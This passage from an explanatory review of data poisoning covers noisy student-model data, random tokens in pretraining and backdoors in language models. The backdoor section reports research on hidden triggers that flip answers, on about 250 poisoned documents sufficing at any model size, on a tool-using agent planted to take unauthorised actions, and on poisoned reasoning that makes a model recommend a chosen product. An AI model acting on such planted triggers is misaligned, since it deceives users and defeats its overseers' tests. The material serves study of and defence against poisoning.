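A model can also find suspicious answers without timing data, because a strong student is unlikely to get an easy question wrong. Zhou and colleagues' model uses this idea to shield its estimates from apparent guesses and mistakes. The survey *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods. HD-KT looks for abnormal answers with two detectors, one based on the student's estimated knowledge and the other on the student's profile. RobustKT tries to separate a student's real pattern of thinking from behaviour caused by random errors.

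Yu and colleagues warn that methods of this kind often rest on idealised assumptions about noise and may not carry over to other students or platforms. Flips spread evenly over a dataset are also idealised noise. Real students probably guess more on hard questions and when they are tired, and those errors would distort the order of skills and students in a way that evenly spread flips do not.

### Overwriting answers and adding them

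A random error overwrites a true answer, whereas the patterned attacks mostly add records and leave much of the original evidence in place. The same poisoning ratio can therefore mean very different amounts of false information.

With 1,000 recorded answers and a ratio of 25%, random errors replace 250 true labels with false ones, if the ratio refers to all records. For the sequential pattern, the ratio can be read in at least two ways. If 250 records belong to the pattern, they make up about 83 runs of three, with about 167 answers falsely recorded as wrong, a third fewer false labels than random errors produce. If there are 250 runs, they contain 500 such answers, twice as many as random errors produce. Under either reading, each run still ends with a right answer, so a student who knew the skill keeps some credit for it.

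Hint abuse differs even more, because it adds hint requests and copied right answers and deletes nothing. If the student already knew the skill, the added right answer is not misleading. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they coded hint requests for models that accept only right or wrong, or whether they left them out. If they left them out, the only added records the models received were the copied answers, which means far fewer false records than the nominal ratio suggests.

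The two conditions therefore differ both in whether the errors are random or patterned and in whether they overwrite right answers or are added to the data. One could separate these effects by overwriting the same number of right answers in both conditions, with the errors scattered in one and placed in fixed runs in the other. One could also add random answers without deleting any right ones. Liu and colleagues report neither comparison.

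### The direction of the flips

Liu and colleagues' description and their summary table differ on whether the random errors flipped answers only from right to wrong or in both directions. At a ratio of 50%, flips in both directions would make the recorded answers random, while flips only from right to wrong would halve each answer's chance of being recorded as right but keep those chances in the same order.

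AFM cannot fit the halved chances perfectly. Chances of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 are evenly spaced in log-odds, 1.79 apart. Halving them gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, with gaps of 0.65 and 1.35. Ability, easiness and practice then no longer add up exactly as the equation requires, so AFM may put some close cases in the wrong order, though it should not lose the ranking altogether. It also has plenty of data, with about 190,000 training records for fewer than 250 parameters on the second dataset.

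Yet AFM's AUC fell by 28.08% on that dataset, enough to take it from 0.70 to guessing. This suggests that the flips may have gone both ways. The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the other large losses:

| Model, dataset and split | Reported fall | Original AUC if the model ended at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| AFM, second, by skill | 28.08% | 0.70 |
| DKT, first, by skill | 23.8% | 0.66 |
| DKT, first, by student | 18.2% | 0.61 |
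| AFM, first, by student | 7.54% | 0.54 |

If all four models ended at chance level, the differences between them would reflect only how well they performed to begin with. AFM would then only appear robust in the last row, because a model that starts at 0.54 can fall very little before reaching chance. Such a low starting point is plausible, since AFM has no information about the ability of new students.

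The DKT rows fit this reading less well. Jiang and colleagues report AUCs of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.81 for DKT on three other educational datasets, and *BKT-LSTM* reports 0.72 on ASSISTments data from 2009–2010. If DKT started at 0.73 on the first dataset, its losses brought it down to 0.56 and 0.60, which is poor but better than guessing. However, figures from other papers are only a loose guide. For standard BKT on ASSISTments data from the same years, Badrinath and colleagues report an AUC of 0.76, while *BKT-LSTM* reports 0.65.

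One-way flips could also have done this much damage under some conditions. If the 50% refers to all records and half or fewer of the answers are right, flipping that many right answers would leave none. Flips that fell unevenly on students or skills would change the ranking. The archive that Liu and colleagues published should settle this, but the article alone does not.

How widely the main result applies depends partly on why flipped answers did more harm than patterned ones. Flipping 50% of the answers at random destroys the signal in any learning problem, so we would learn little about student models in particular from a collapse at that rate. Losses at 5% would be more informative, because symmetric flips at that rate shrink every difference in the chance of a right answer by only a tenth.

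### Errors in mastery that AUC does not reveal

Tutoring software acts on estimates of mastery, and these can be badly wrong when the predicted answers are nearly right. Take the BKT example again, with half of the right answers flipped during training, so that the model has learned a slip chance of 0.55 and a guess chance of 0.10. A real student now gives two wrong answers:

| | BKT trained on clean data | BKT trained on flipped data |
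|---|---|---|
| K before the answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| K after two wrong answers | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Predicted chance that the next answer is right | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The predictions differ by three percentage points, but the second model's estimate of the chance of mastery is more than three times as high, because it has learned a higher rate of wrong answers among students who know the skill. Although the false records make students look worse than they are, training on them can make the model overestimate a student who is actually struggling.

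This kind of error can arise because BKT has to infer mastery from answers alone. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known difficulty with the model: several sets of parameters may explain the same data equally well. For example, if the slip and learning chances are both 0.10, a prior of 0.60 with a guess chance of 0.20 gives the same average success rate at every step as a prior of 0.30 with a guess chance of 0.50. Both give 62% on the first question, 64.8% on the second, and so on. Yet the first set of parameters implies that most students know the skill at the start, while the second implies that most do not. Individual sequences of answers can help to tell the two apart, but only if there are enough of them and the answers are reliable.

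Hint abuse adds correct answers that students did not earn, and BKT can account for them by raising either its estimate of mastery or the guess probability. Raising the mastery estimate would do more harm, because it would move students on to harder work too early. AUC could stay almost unchanged in either case.

Measuring the damage would require independent evidence of what the students know, such as a test taken after they finish using the software. *Predicting Students’ Future Success* describes earlier research that compared such test scores with the ability estimates of models trained on ordinary data. The models that were best at predicting the next answer were not necessarily good at estimating students' abilities.

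## Backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact

A knowledge-tracing model's estimates of mastery can go badly wrong while its test scores barely change. People who plant backdoors try to create a similar mismatch between a model's test scores and its behavior. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In some training examples, however, an odd phrase comes before the question, and the answer agrees with the user. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the trained model answers "Lima" without the phrase and "Quito" with it. Its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%, and the attack success rate with the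 phrase is close to 100%.

### Why one model can hold two rules

Suppose that answers in some situation are right 90% of the time, and that the training data contain 10,000 of them. A poisoner adds 100 more that carry a marker found nowhere else, all recorded as wrong. A model that cannot detect the marker has to make one prediction for all 10,100 answers, and the best one is 9,000/10,100, or 0.891. A model that can detect the marker can make two:

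| | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | 10,000 | 0 |
| Poisoned answers | 0 | 100 |
| Best prediction of a right answer | 0.90 | 0 |

DKT's penalty is about 2.2 on each poisoned answer for the single prediction and almost zero for the separate prediction. Training therefore favours the separate prediction. No clean answer carries the marker, so the clean data contain no evidence against that prediction.

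This model predicts "wrong" for every marked case. But even if one test case in 10,000 carried the marker, the model's overall accuracy could fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The model must be able to learn the extra rule as well as the true one. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) defines "memorization capacity" as roughly the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can memorise on top of the true rule. A backdoor exists exactly when this capacity is above zero for the inputs that an attacker could produce, and a capacity of k allows k backdoors at once.

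Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how the success of a backdoor depends on trigger strength and the share of poisoned examples, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. A share π of one class of training examples carries a trigger of strength α and a false label. If the classifier is linear, attack success depends on πα², so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the classifier can learn a feature that detects the trigger, success depends on πα⁴, and the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, when π is small, the change in clean accuracy is at most proportional to π², so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts that change to about a hundredth.

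### Backdoors in bank records

Most early research on backdoors dealt with images or text. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024; first version 2023) tried them on records of bank customers' spending. Each record is an ordered list of codes for the kinds of merchant a customer paid. The models used these codes to predict whether customers would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married. The researchers tested four kinds of neural network, including a transformer, the design behind today's language models. They added rare codes as markers to 10% of the training sequences and reversed the labels of those sequences.

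| Task | Sequences | Accuracy on clean data | Planted answer given on marked data | Expected if the model ignored the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the bank | 3,890 | 55–64% | 41–67% | 36–45% |
| Age group | 29,862 | 58–64% | 48–76% | 36–42% |
| Marital status | 721,580 | 62–63% | 82–86% | 37–38% |

The planted answer is always the opposite of the true one, so a model unaffected by the marker would still give the planted answer whenever it made an ordinary mistake. The last column shows this error rate. Measured against that rate, the backdoor worked well in all four networks only on the marital status task. On the first task, one network gave the planted answer 41% of the time, hardly more than the 38% expected from its ordinary mistakes.

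The poisoning ratio was 10% for every task, but the number of poisoned sequences ranged from fewer than 400 for the first task to perhaps 70,000 for marital status. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint that the number matters more than the ratio.

Clean accuracy was the same to three decimal places before and after this attack because Ermilova and colleagues started from a clean model and let training change only the numbers that represent the rare codes. Accuracy also could not have fallen far, since guessing would have given 50%.

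The researchers also let training change the whole model. Most of the poisoned models still performed about as well as clean ones, though the backdoor failed in some runs. As the ratio rose, success on marked sequences approached 100% and clean accuracy did not fall substantially. Markers made of common codes had to be longer to work, as one would expect, because those codes also occur in clean sequences with true labels.

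Average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual predictions change. On the first task, one poisoned model made the same prediction as the clean model for only 62% of ordinary customers. Some of that disagreement may come from retraining alone, since the accuracy of these models was so close to chance. Ermilova and colleagues do not report how often two clean models agree.

### About 250 documents

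Language models learn from so much text that even a tiny percentage of it amounts to many documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

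Souly and colleagues put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set, with gibberish following a trigger, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured the effect by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

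The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier study assumed that attackers control 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The example with the marker suggests that the extra clean text made so little difference because it did not contain the trigger, and so gave the model no evidence about what should follow it. Seddik and Seddik offer their result as another possible mechanism, but it explains the finding only in part. By their formula, if the poisoned share fell 22-fold, the trigger would still need to be about 2.2 times as strong, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs for larger models.

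Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, to separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from that of model size. This time the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. They varied the share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, almost regardless of the share. Each poisoned example was less effective when there were many in the same batch (the group of examples used for a single update). They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

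The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundred times as much data raises the number needed by only about a sixth. The number needed does depend on how the model is trained, and with 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate (the size of each update) moved it from 20 to 90.

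The poisoning ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a backdoor will work. Ninety poisoned examples are 9% of a dataset of 1,000 and 0.09% of a dataset of 100,000. A data buyer who tolerated up to 0.1% bad examples would reject the first dataset and accept the second, although the backdoor works about equally well in both. The ratio is much more informative for random label flips, which fall evenly on every context.

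Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved almost normally. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model on eight standard tests, and no score changed by more than one percentage point. A poisoned model has to be compared with a clean model trained in the same way, because otherwise a loss caused by fine-tuning could be blamed on the poison. In the team's fine-tuning experiments, the original Llama model scored 95% on 100 easy science questions, a version fine-tuned on poisoned data scored 75%, and a version fine-tuned on clean data scored only 50%.

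### Failed attacks and hidden ones

If a model's ordinary scores stay the same after poisoning, the attack may have failed, or it may have worked on inputs that the test does not include. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the model in the targeted context.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors that left ordinary accuracy largely intact at a poisoning ratio of about 1%. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The trigger was a type of task rather than a phrase. In the main experiments, for example, the model was meant to mention a certain country or year in any poem a user requested. Attack success averaged 38.8% and reached a maximum of 91.5%. The planted content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard tests changed by an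 average of one percentage point.

Some versions of the attack worked far better than others:

| Condition | Attack success | Alternative | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small add-on to the model | 43.1% | Training the whole model | 4.7% |
| Inserting any year from a list | 77.9% | Inserting any person's name from a list | 12.7% |
| Texts of 100 words | 33.7% | Texts of 1,000 words | 11.4% |

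Scores on ordinary tests were comparable whether Sun and colleagues trained an add-on or the whole model, so nobody could have used the scores to tell which models had learned the planted behaviour.

The sequential pattern in the student data had almost no effect, but Liu and colleagues did not measure what their models predicted after the pattern, so a similar question remains open.

### Effects that spread beyond the trigger

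The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs can be far higher than the 50 to 90 that sufficed for language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that made a 4-billion-parameter model that operates software tools add an unauthorised action under a certain condition. The study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when almost half the data were poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000.

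In these experiments, whether the backdoor stayed hidden depended largely on the ratio of clean to poisoned examples. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models took the unauthorised action on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. Apart from the trigger, a triggered request looks almost the same as an ordinary one, so the model needs clean examples to learn that the trigger is what matters.

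Souly and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Pythia. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but this largely disappeared with further training on clean data. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) also cites two earlier studies in which harmful triggers worsened a model's behaviour even on inputs without the trigger.

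An attacker can also exploit this kind of spread. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning in 10 of 1,000 training examples. All ten were organic chemistry problems, and their final answers stayed correct. The trained model recommended a commercial product the researchers had chosen in 69% of its answers about online privacy. An inspector who checked only the final answers, or only examples about privacy, would have missed the cause.

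### Targets that are hard to poison

The attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to learn. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the ten poisoned examples for "any year" contained only seven different years, but the models went on to use an average of 39, so they had learned the category. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen, which explains the low success rate. Sun and colleagues suggest that long texts are harder to poison because the planted words make up a smaller part of them, which dilutes the training signal.

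Complicated triggers can also be hard to learn. In one experiment in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together. With ten phrases, the model failed to learn the rule in most runs, even from 10,000 examples.

False beliefs are harder to plant than product recommendations. Chaudhari and colleagues tried to make a model misunderstand a basic chemistry concept and succeeded in 43% of answers at best, compared with 79% when they had it recommend a fictional chemistry textbook. They think the false concept was harder to plant because it conflicted with correct information from the model's earlier training. Hardly anything in the clean data contradicted the recommendation.

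The same reasoning may apply to attacks on a single test case, which have no trigger to set the case apart. When Xu and colleagues repeated their image experiments on a second type of network, the stronger of two attacks always succeeded on the pictures that clean models classified least consistently. On the most consistently classified pictures, it succeeded 9% or 22% of the time, depending on the false class.

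Further training may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, attack success fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know what that behaviour was could not choose them so well. In earlier research they cite, backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, though the researchers had not planted those backdoors during pretraining.

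## Random tokens in language-model pretraining

Random text, unlike a flipped answer in a student's record, may be recognisable even without a trigger. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained small language models on data containing up to 20% random tokens and found that they predicted ordinary text almost as well as without the noise. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found that random tokens can make training fail outright, in one model when they made up only 5% of the data.

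Web data contains random text, for example where software has decoded a page with the wrong character set or where a page lists hash codes, which are strings such as 4f2a9c1e0d that identify files. Developers filter out much of this text, but perfect filtering would cost too much at the scale of the web.

### Random text in blocks of its own

Ru and colleagues used models with the design and size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The clean data was OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To imitate gibberish, they drew tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000, made about 100 of them more frequent, and appended these tokens to the training data. The poisoning ratio was 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens.

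The training code builds on nanoGPT, which normally takes passages from random places in the data, so the gibberish would have turned up throughout training and not just at the end. Each passage was only 1,024 tokens long, so nearly every one was either entirely real or entirely random.

The models' loss, measured in nats, is the average of the penalty −ln(y) described earlier for DKT, where y is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. On clean test text, training with 5% random tokens raised the loss by about 0.2%, and training with 20% raised it by about 1%. Part of this increase arose because the noisy runs included less real text in the same number of training steps. A larger model, with 774 million parameters, had a loss of 2.83 after 100,000 steps with 5% noise and 2.82 without it. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with random noise did slightly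 better than the model trained without it, which Ru and colleagues did not expect.

Random tokens would have raised the loss much more if they had been scattered unpredictably through every document. At a ratio of 5%, the best model would have to assign 5% of its probability to noise at every step. Each real token would then get only 95% of the probability it would have had without noise, which adds −ln(0.95), or 0.051 nats, to the loss. The table compares this with the increases that Ru and colleagues found, taking 2.9 nats as the loss without noise.

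| Random tokens | Increase found with separate blocks | Increase expected from scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.006 nats | 0.051 nats |
| 20% | about 0.03 nats | 0.223 nats |

The blocks of gibberish did only about an eighth of the damage expected from scattered tokens, even though the last column excludes the harm that scattered tokens do to the context.

### Why the gibberish cost so little

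In their explanation, Ru and colleagues assume that real text and gibberish never share a prefix (the tokens before the one to be predicted), which makes the corruption separable. Any token can begin either kind of passage, so the assumption isn't strictly true, but it is nearly true after a few tokens. A vocabulary of 50,256 tokens allows about 127 trillion three-token sequences, and 8 billion tokens of real text can contain at most 8 billion of them. If every token is equally likely in the noise, at most about one in 16,000 random three-token sequences also occurs in the real text.

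Without shared prefixes, the loss on the whole dataset is a simple weighted sum, where e is again the poisoning ratio:

total loss = e · (loss on noise) + (1 − e) · (loss on clean text)

A model with unlimited capacity could minimise both parts at once. A real model may have to give up some accuracy on clean text to improve on noise, and Ru and colleagues worked out when that trade lowers the total. Let p_clean and p_noise be the typical probabilities that a model trained only on clean text gives to the next token in each kind of text. Suppose that every gain in p_noise costs c times as much in p_clean. A small trade of this kind pays only if

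e · p_clean > (1 − e) · c · p_noise

A loss of 2.9 nats corresponds to a p_clean of 0.055, and an even guess among all the tokens gives a p_noise of 0.00002. With these values and a ratio of 5%, giving up accuracy on real text to predict the noise better lowers the total loss only if c is below about 146. Ru and colleagues argue that c is very large for random text, because there is almost nothing in it to learn. A model can't do better than an even guess on evenly distributed noise, however much accuracy it gives up on real text. In Ru and colleagues' runs, the loss on the noise fell very slowly.

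Ru and colleagues use the same argument to explain why one model can learn both English and French, which also have mostly different prefixes. But the argument is about the best possible model, which training may never reach. They acknowledge that they did not analyse how noise affects the course of training, so their proof does not rule out a collapse partway through.

### Noise drawn from fewer tokens

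The inequality also implies that more predictable noise should raise the loss less, because a higher p_noise makes the trade less attractive. Ru and colleagues tested this by drawing 5% noise from a Gaussian distribution over the tokens' ID numbers, so that about 95% of the noise came from some 2,000 tokens. As predicted, the model trained with this noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with the same share of the broader noise.

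But it did worse in one later test. Ru and colleagues froze each pretrained model and trained a small classifier on its outputs for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. They tried a linear classifier, which only adds up the model's outputs with fixed weights, and a small neural network.

| Noise in pretraining | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, small network |
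|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 5%, broad | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20%, broad | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5%, Gaussian | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Gaussian noise lowered the linear classifier's score by 1.4 percentage points but did not lower the small network's. The model's outputs probably still contained the useful information, but in a form that a linear classifier could not fully use. Ru and colleagues also designed an extra training penalty that makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. The penalty raised the linear score after Gaussian noise to 70.7%, but it also raised the clean model's score to 71.9%, so it seems to help generally rather than correct for noise specifically.

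### Random tokens inside real documents

Zhang and colleagues added noise to real documents from the training data for Meta's Llama 4 models. They either inserted random tokens between the real ones or overwrote real tokens with random ones. At a noise ratio of 55%, a 1,000-token document gains about 1,222 random tokens by insertion, or loses about 550 of its own by overwriting. They drew the random tokens from the first 5, 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, or from all 200,000. They included the smaller sets because real noise often uses a limited set of tokens, as in hash codes, which contain only digits and a few letters. But hash codes are continuous strings, while most of the noise in this experiment was scattered among ordinary words.

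Zhang and colleagues counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous lowest value for at least 600 consecutive steps. A rise of 0.5 nats lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 40%. Whether a run diverges depends partly on chance. Two of four runs of one model with 15% noise diverged, although the runs differed only in their random seed. The researchers therefore ran every setting 20 times and reported the share that diverged. Without noise, no run diverged at any model size.

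This definition leaves out brief spikes from which the loss quickly recovers. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that a few tokens with enormous losses account for most of the height of such a spike. In a model with 162 million parameters, skipping as little as 0.2% of the tokens removed the major spikes but made the model learn less well overall. A token with a very high loss is therefore not necessarily bad data.

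The type of noise made a large difference to divergence. In a model with 540 million parameters and 55% noise, Zhang and colleagues found that:

- narrower noise vocabularies caused more runs to diverge;
- inserting noise caused more divergence than overwriting, although insertion preserves all of the real text;
- it made hardly any difference whether the noise tokens were common or rare in real text.

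They then used the most destabilising type of noise, five tokens inserted at random, to study the effects of the poisoning ratio and model size. More noise led to more divergence at every size. With 540 million parameters, none of the 20 runs diverged at 30% noise and all did at 70%.

Larger models diverged more often, mainly because they were deeper. Widening a 10-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect. Increasing the number of layers from 5 to 35 had a much greater effect, even though the deepest model had only 2.5 billion parameters. That 35-layer model diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%) at a ratio of 5%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

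Even in the runs that did not diverge, loss on clean tokens rose with the amount of noise, as it did in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), where random bytes replaced an assistant's answers.

### Telling noise from a high learning rate

A learning rate that is too high can also make training diverge, so a developer with a failed run needs to know which problem to fix. Zhang and colleagues found a clue in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much weight to give each earlier token. For each pair of tokens, the model computes a score called an attention logit from two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k, each of length d:

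logit = (q · k) / √d

A function called softmax then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1. If the logits of two tokens differ by 10, the token with the higher logit gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the other. When logits reach the thousands, almost all the weight tends to fall on a single token, which makes training unstable.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit after 1,000 steps, when the earliest divergences occurred. With clean data and high learning rates, divergence appeared in settings where this logit exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800, and the logit stayed below 4,000 even in settings where all 20 runs diverged. Both thresholds held for models of several sizes. A largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000 in a failed run therefore suggests that noisy data caused the failure. High learning rates also made the models'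 parameters grow, but higher noise ratios did not.

Other developers could not simply copy these numbers. The earlier research on high learning rates, which Zhang and colleagues reproduced, had put the threshold at 10,000, measured after 2,000 steps of a longer training schedule.

Cleaning the data gave the best results. When that isn't possible, Zhang and colleagues recommend QK-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys before the model multiplies them, keeping the logits small. No runs with QK-layernorm diverged, even at 70% noise.

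### Differences between the two experiments

| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million, with one check at 774 million | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
| Place of the noise | separate blocks | inside documents |
| Tokens used as noise | about 50,000, or mostly about 2,000 | 5 to 200,000, in most experiments 5 |
| Poisoning ratio, by tokens | 1% to 20% | 5% to 70% |
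| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0185, adjusted for model width |
| Runs per setting | 1 | 20 |
| Main measure | loss on clean text | share of runs that diverge |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the range of the noise, since Ru and colleagues had drawn theirs from the full vocabulary. That may well be part of the reason, but Ru and colleagues had also put their noise in separate blocks, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss.

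The learning rates may matter too. Zhang and colleagues' method lowers the rate for wider models. In its usual version, most layers of the 540-million-parameter model would train at about 0.005, still nearly eight times the rate that Ru and colleagues used. On clean data, that model trained stably at this rate but diverged at rates two to three times as high. Noise may have been enough to destabilise runs that were already close to diverging.

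Ru and colleagues could also have missed an occasional failure. They trained five GPT-2 models with noise, including the larger one. If each had a 15% chance of diverging, all five would still have trained without diverging 44% of the time. The larger model, which had the standard 36-layer design for its size, trained normally with 5% noise, but so did 17 of Zhang and colleagues' 20 runs with 35 layers.

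The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Random text can make some training runs fail while having almost no effect on the loss of the runs that succeed.

### How far separability explains the gap

Separability accounts well for the tiny losses that Ru and colleagues found. It also explains why noise inside documents must damage predictions. A random token can follow any real one, so the model can't predict when the next random token will appear. At 55% noise, it must assign 55% of its probability to noise at every step, which adds −ln(0.45), or 0.80 nats, to the loss on real tokens.

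But separability does not explain which types of noise made training diverge. The narrowest noise, which used only five tokens, was the most destabilising. If Ru and colleagues' reasoning about loss carried over to stability, it should have been the safest. A model should be able to recognise these noise tokens easily once they have appeared. When a noise token is due, an even guess among five also gives a loss of only 1.6 nats, compared with 12.2 nats for an even guess among 200,000.

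The comparison of common and rare noise tokens is a weak test of separability, because the choice of tokens hardly changed how recognisable the noise was. A token that never occurs in real text can only be noise, but even in the most common set of five tokens, about 98% of the appearances were noise. Each of those five occurred about 12 million times in the real text, and a full training run at 55% noise adds about 570 million copies of each.

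Repetition may explain why narrow noise is dangerous. Each training step in these experiments processed about 260,000 tokens. At 55% noise, a step included about 29,000 copies of each noise token when the noise came from five tokens, but less than one copy of each, on average, when it came from the full vocabulary. Thousands of copies of a token could push the same parameters in the same direction at every step, while the effects of broader noise would largely cancel out. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to put the five-token noise in separate documents, keep everything else unchanged, and see whether runs still diverge.

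In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) suggest a related problem, in which models needlessly use earlier corrupted tokens to predict later ones. They added noise by replacing whole sequences with random tokens. Before training on this noisy data, some models were briefly trained on artificial sequences that looked random but had some structure. These models gradually gave less weight to links between corrupted tokens during the noisy training, and ended with a lower loss on clean text than models that had skipped the artificial sequences. With 15% noise, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 49% fewer tokens of normal pretraining to match the final loss of a model that had skipped them.

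This does not prove that the links between corrupted tokens caused the harm. To keep noise separate, a model has to detect that it is in the middle of gibberish, which requires using earlier random tokens in some way.

### Junk that resembles useful text

Separate passages can still do a lot of harm if they look like useful ones. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies with details such as each person's date of birth, university and employer, then estimated how many bits each model had stored. When every useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the models stored about one bit per parameter.

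Next, they made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk biographies, written in the same style about 100 million other people, most of whom appeared less than once. They trained for longer so that each useful fact still appeared at least 100 times.

| Junk | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, relative to training without junk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people | 100 | as little as 5% |
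| 100 million people | 300 | about 33% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 77% |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 100 | about 50% |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 people | 100 | 100% |

The baseline for every row is 100 appearances with no junk. The mark was a special token at the start of each useful biography. It contained no biographical facts, but it let the model distinguish the useful text from the junk, which cut the damage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. This is much more direct evidence for separability than the contrast between Ru and Zhang's experiments, because only the mark changed. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar benefit by putting a site's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each passage.

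Junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, even without a mark. A model can learn so few biographies early in training, after which it has little more to learn from them. Repetition thus made the junk biographies harmless, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments narrow, repetitive noise did the most harm. Zhang and colleagues measured divergence, while the biography study measured stored knowledge. The junk biographies were also complete paragraphs that never interrupted a useful one, whereas the random tokens broke up the sentences the models were supposed to learn.

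## How damage grows with the share of corrupted text

A developer who removes half of the corrupted text from a dataset might remove three-quarters of the damage or less than a third of it, depending on how steeply damage rises with the poisoning ratio. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured this rise for language models and found that a power law fitted it well:

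D = C · e^a

D is the damage, e is the poisoning ratio, C sets the overall scale, and the exponent a determines how fast the damage grows.

| Exponent a | Damage when the ratio doubles | Damage when the ratio rises tenfold | Damage at a ratio of 1%, if it is 5% at a ratio of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 0.05% |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 1.6% |

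With an exponent of 2, a little corruption does almost no harm. With an exponent of 0.5, damage rises fastest at the lowest levels of corruption, so a dataset has to be very clean before the damage becomes negligible.

If the damage from two kinds of corruption grows with different exponents, the kind that does more damage at a low share of corrupted text can do less at a high share. Suppose the first kind does damage of 0.2 · e and the second 2 · e^1.5, where e is the share of corrupted text. They are equally harmful at 1%. At 0.1% the first does about three times as much damage as the second, and at 10% the second does about three times as much as the first. An experiment at a single share therefore can't establish which kind is worse in general.

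### Random bytes and French

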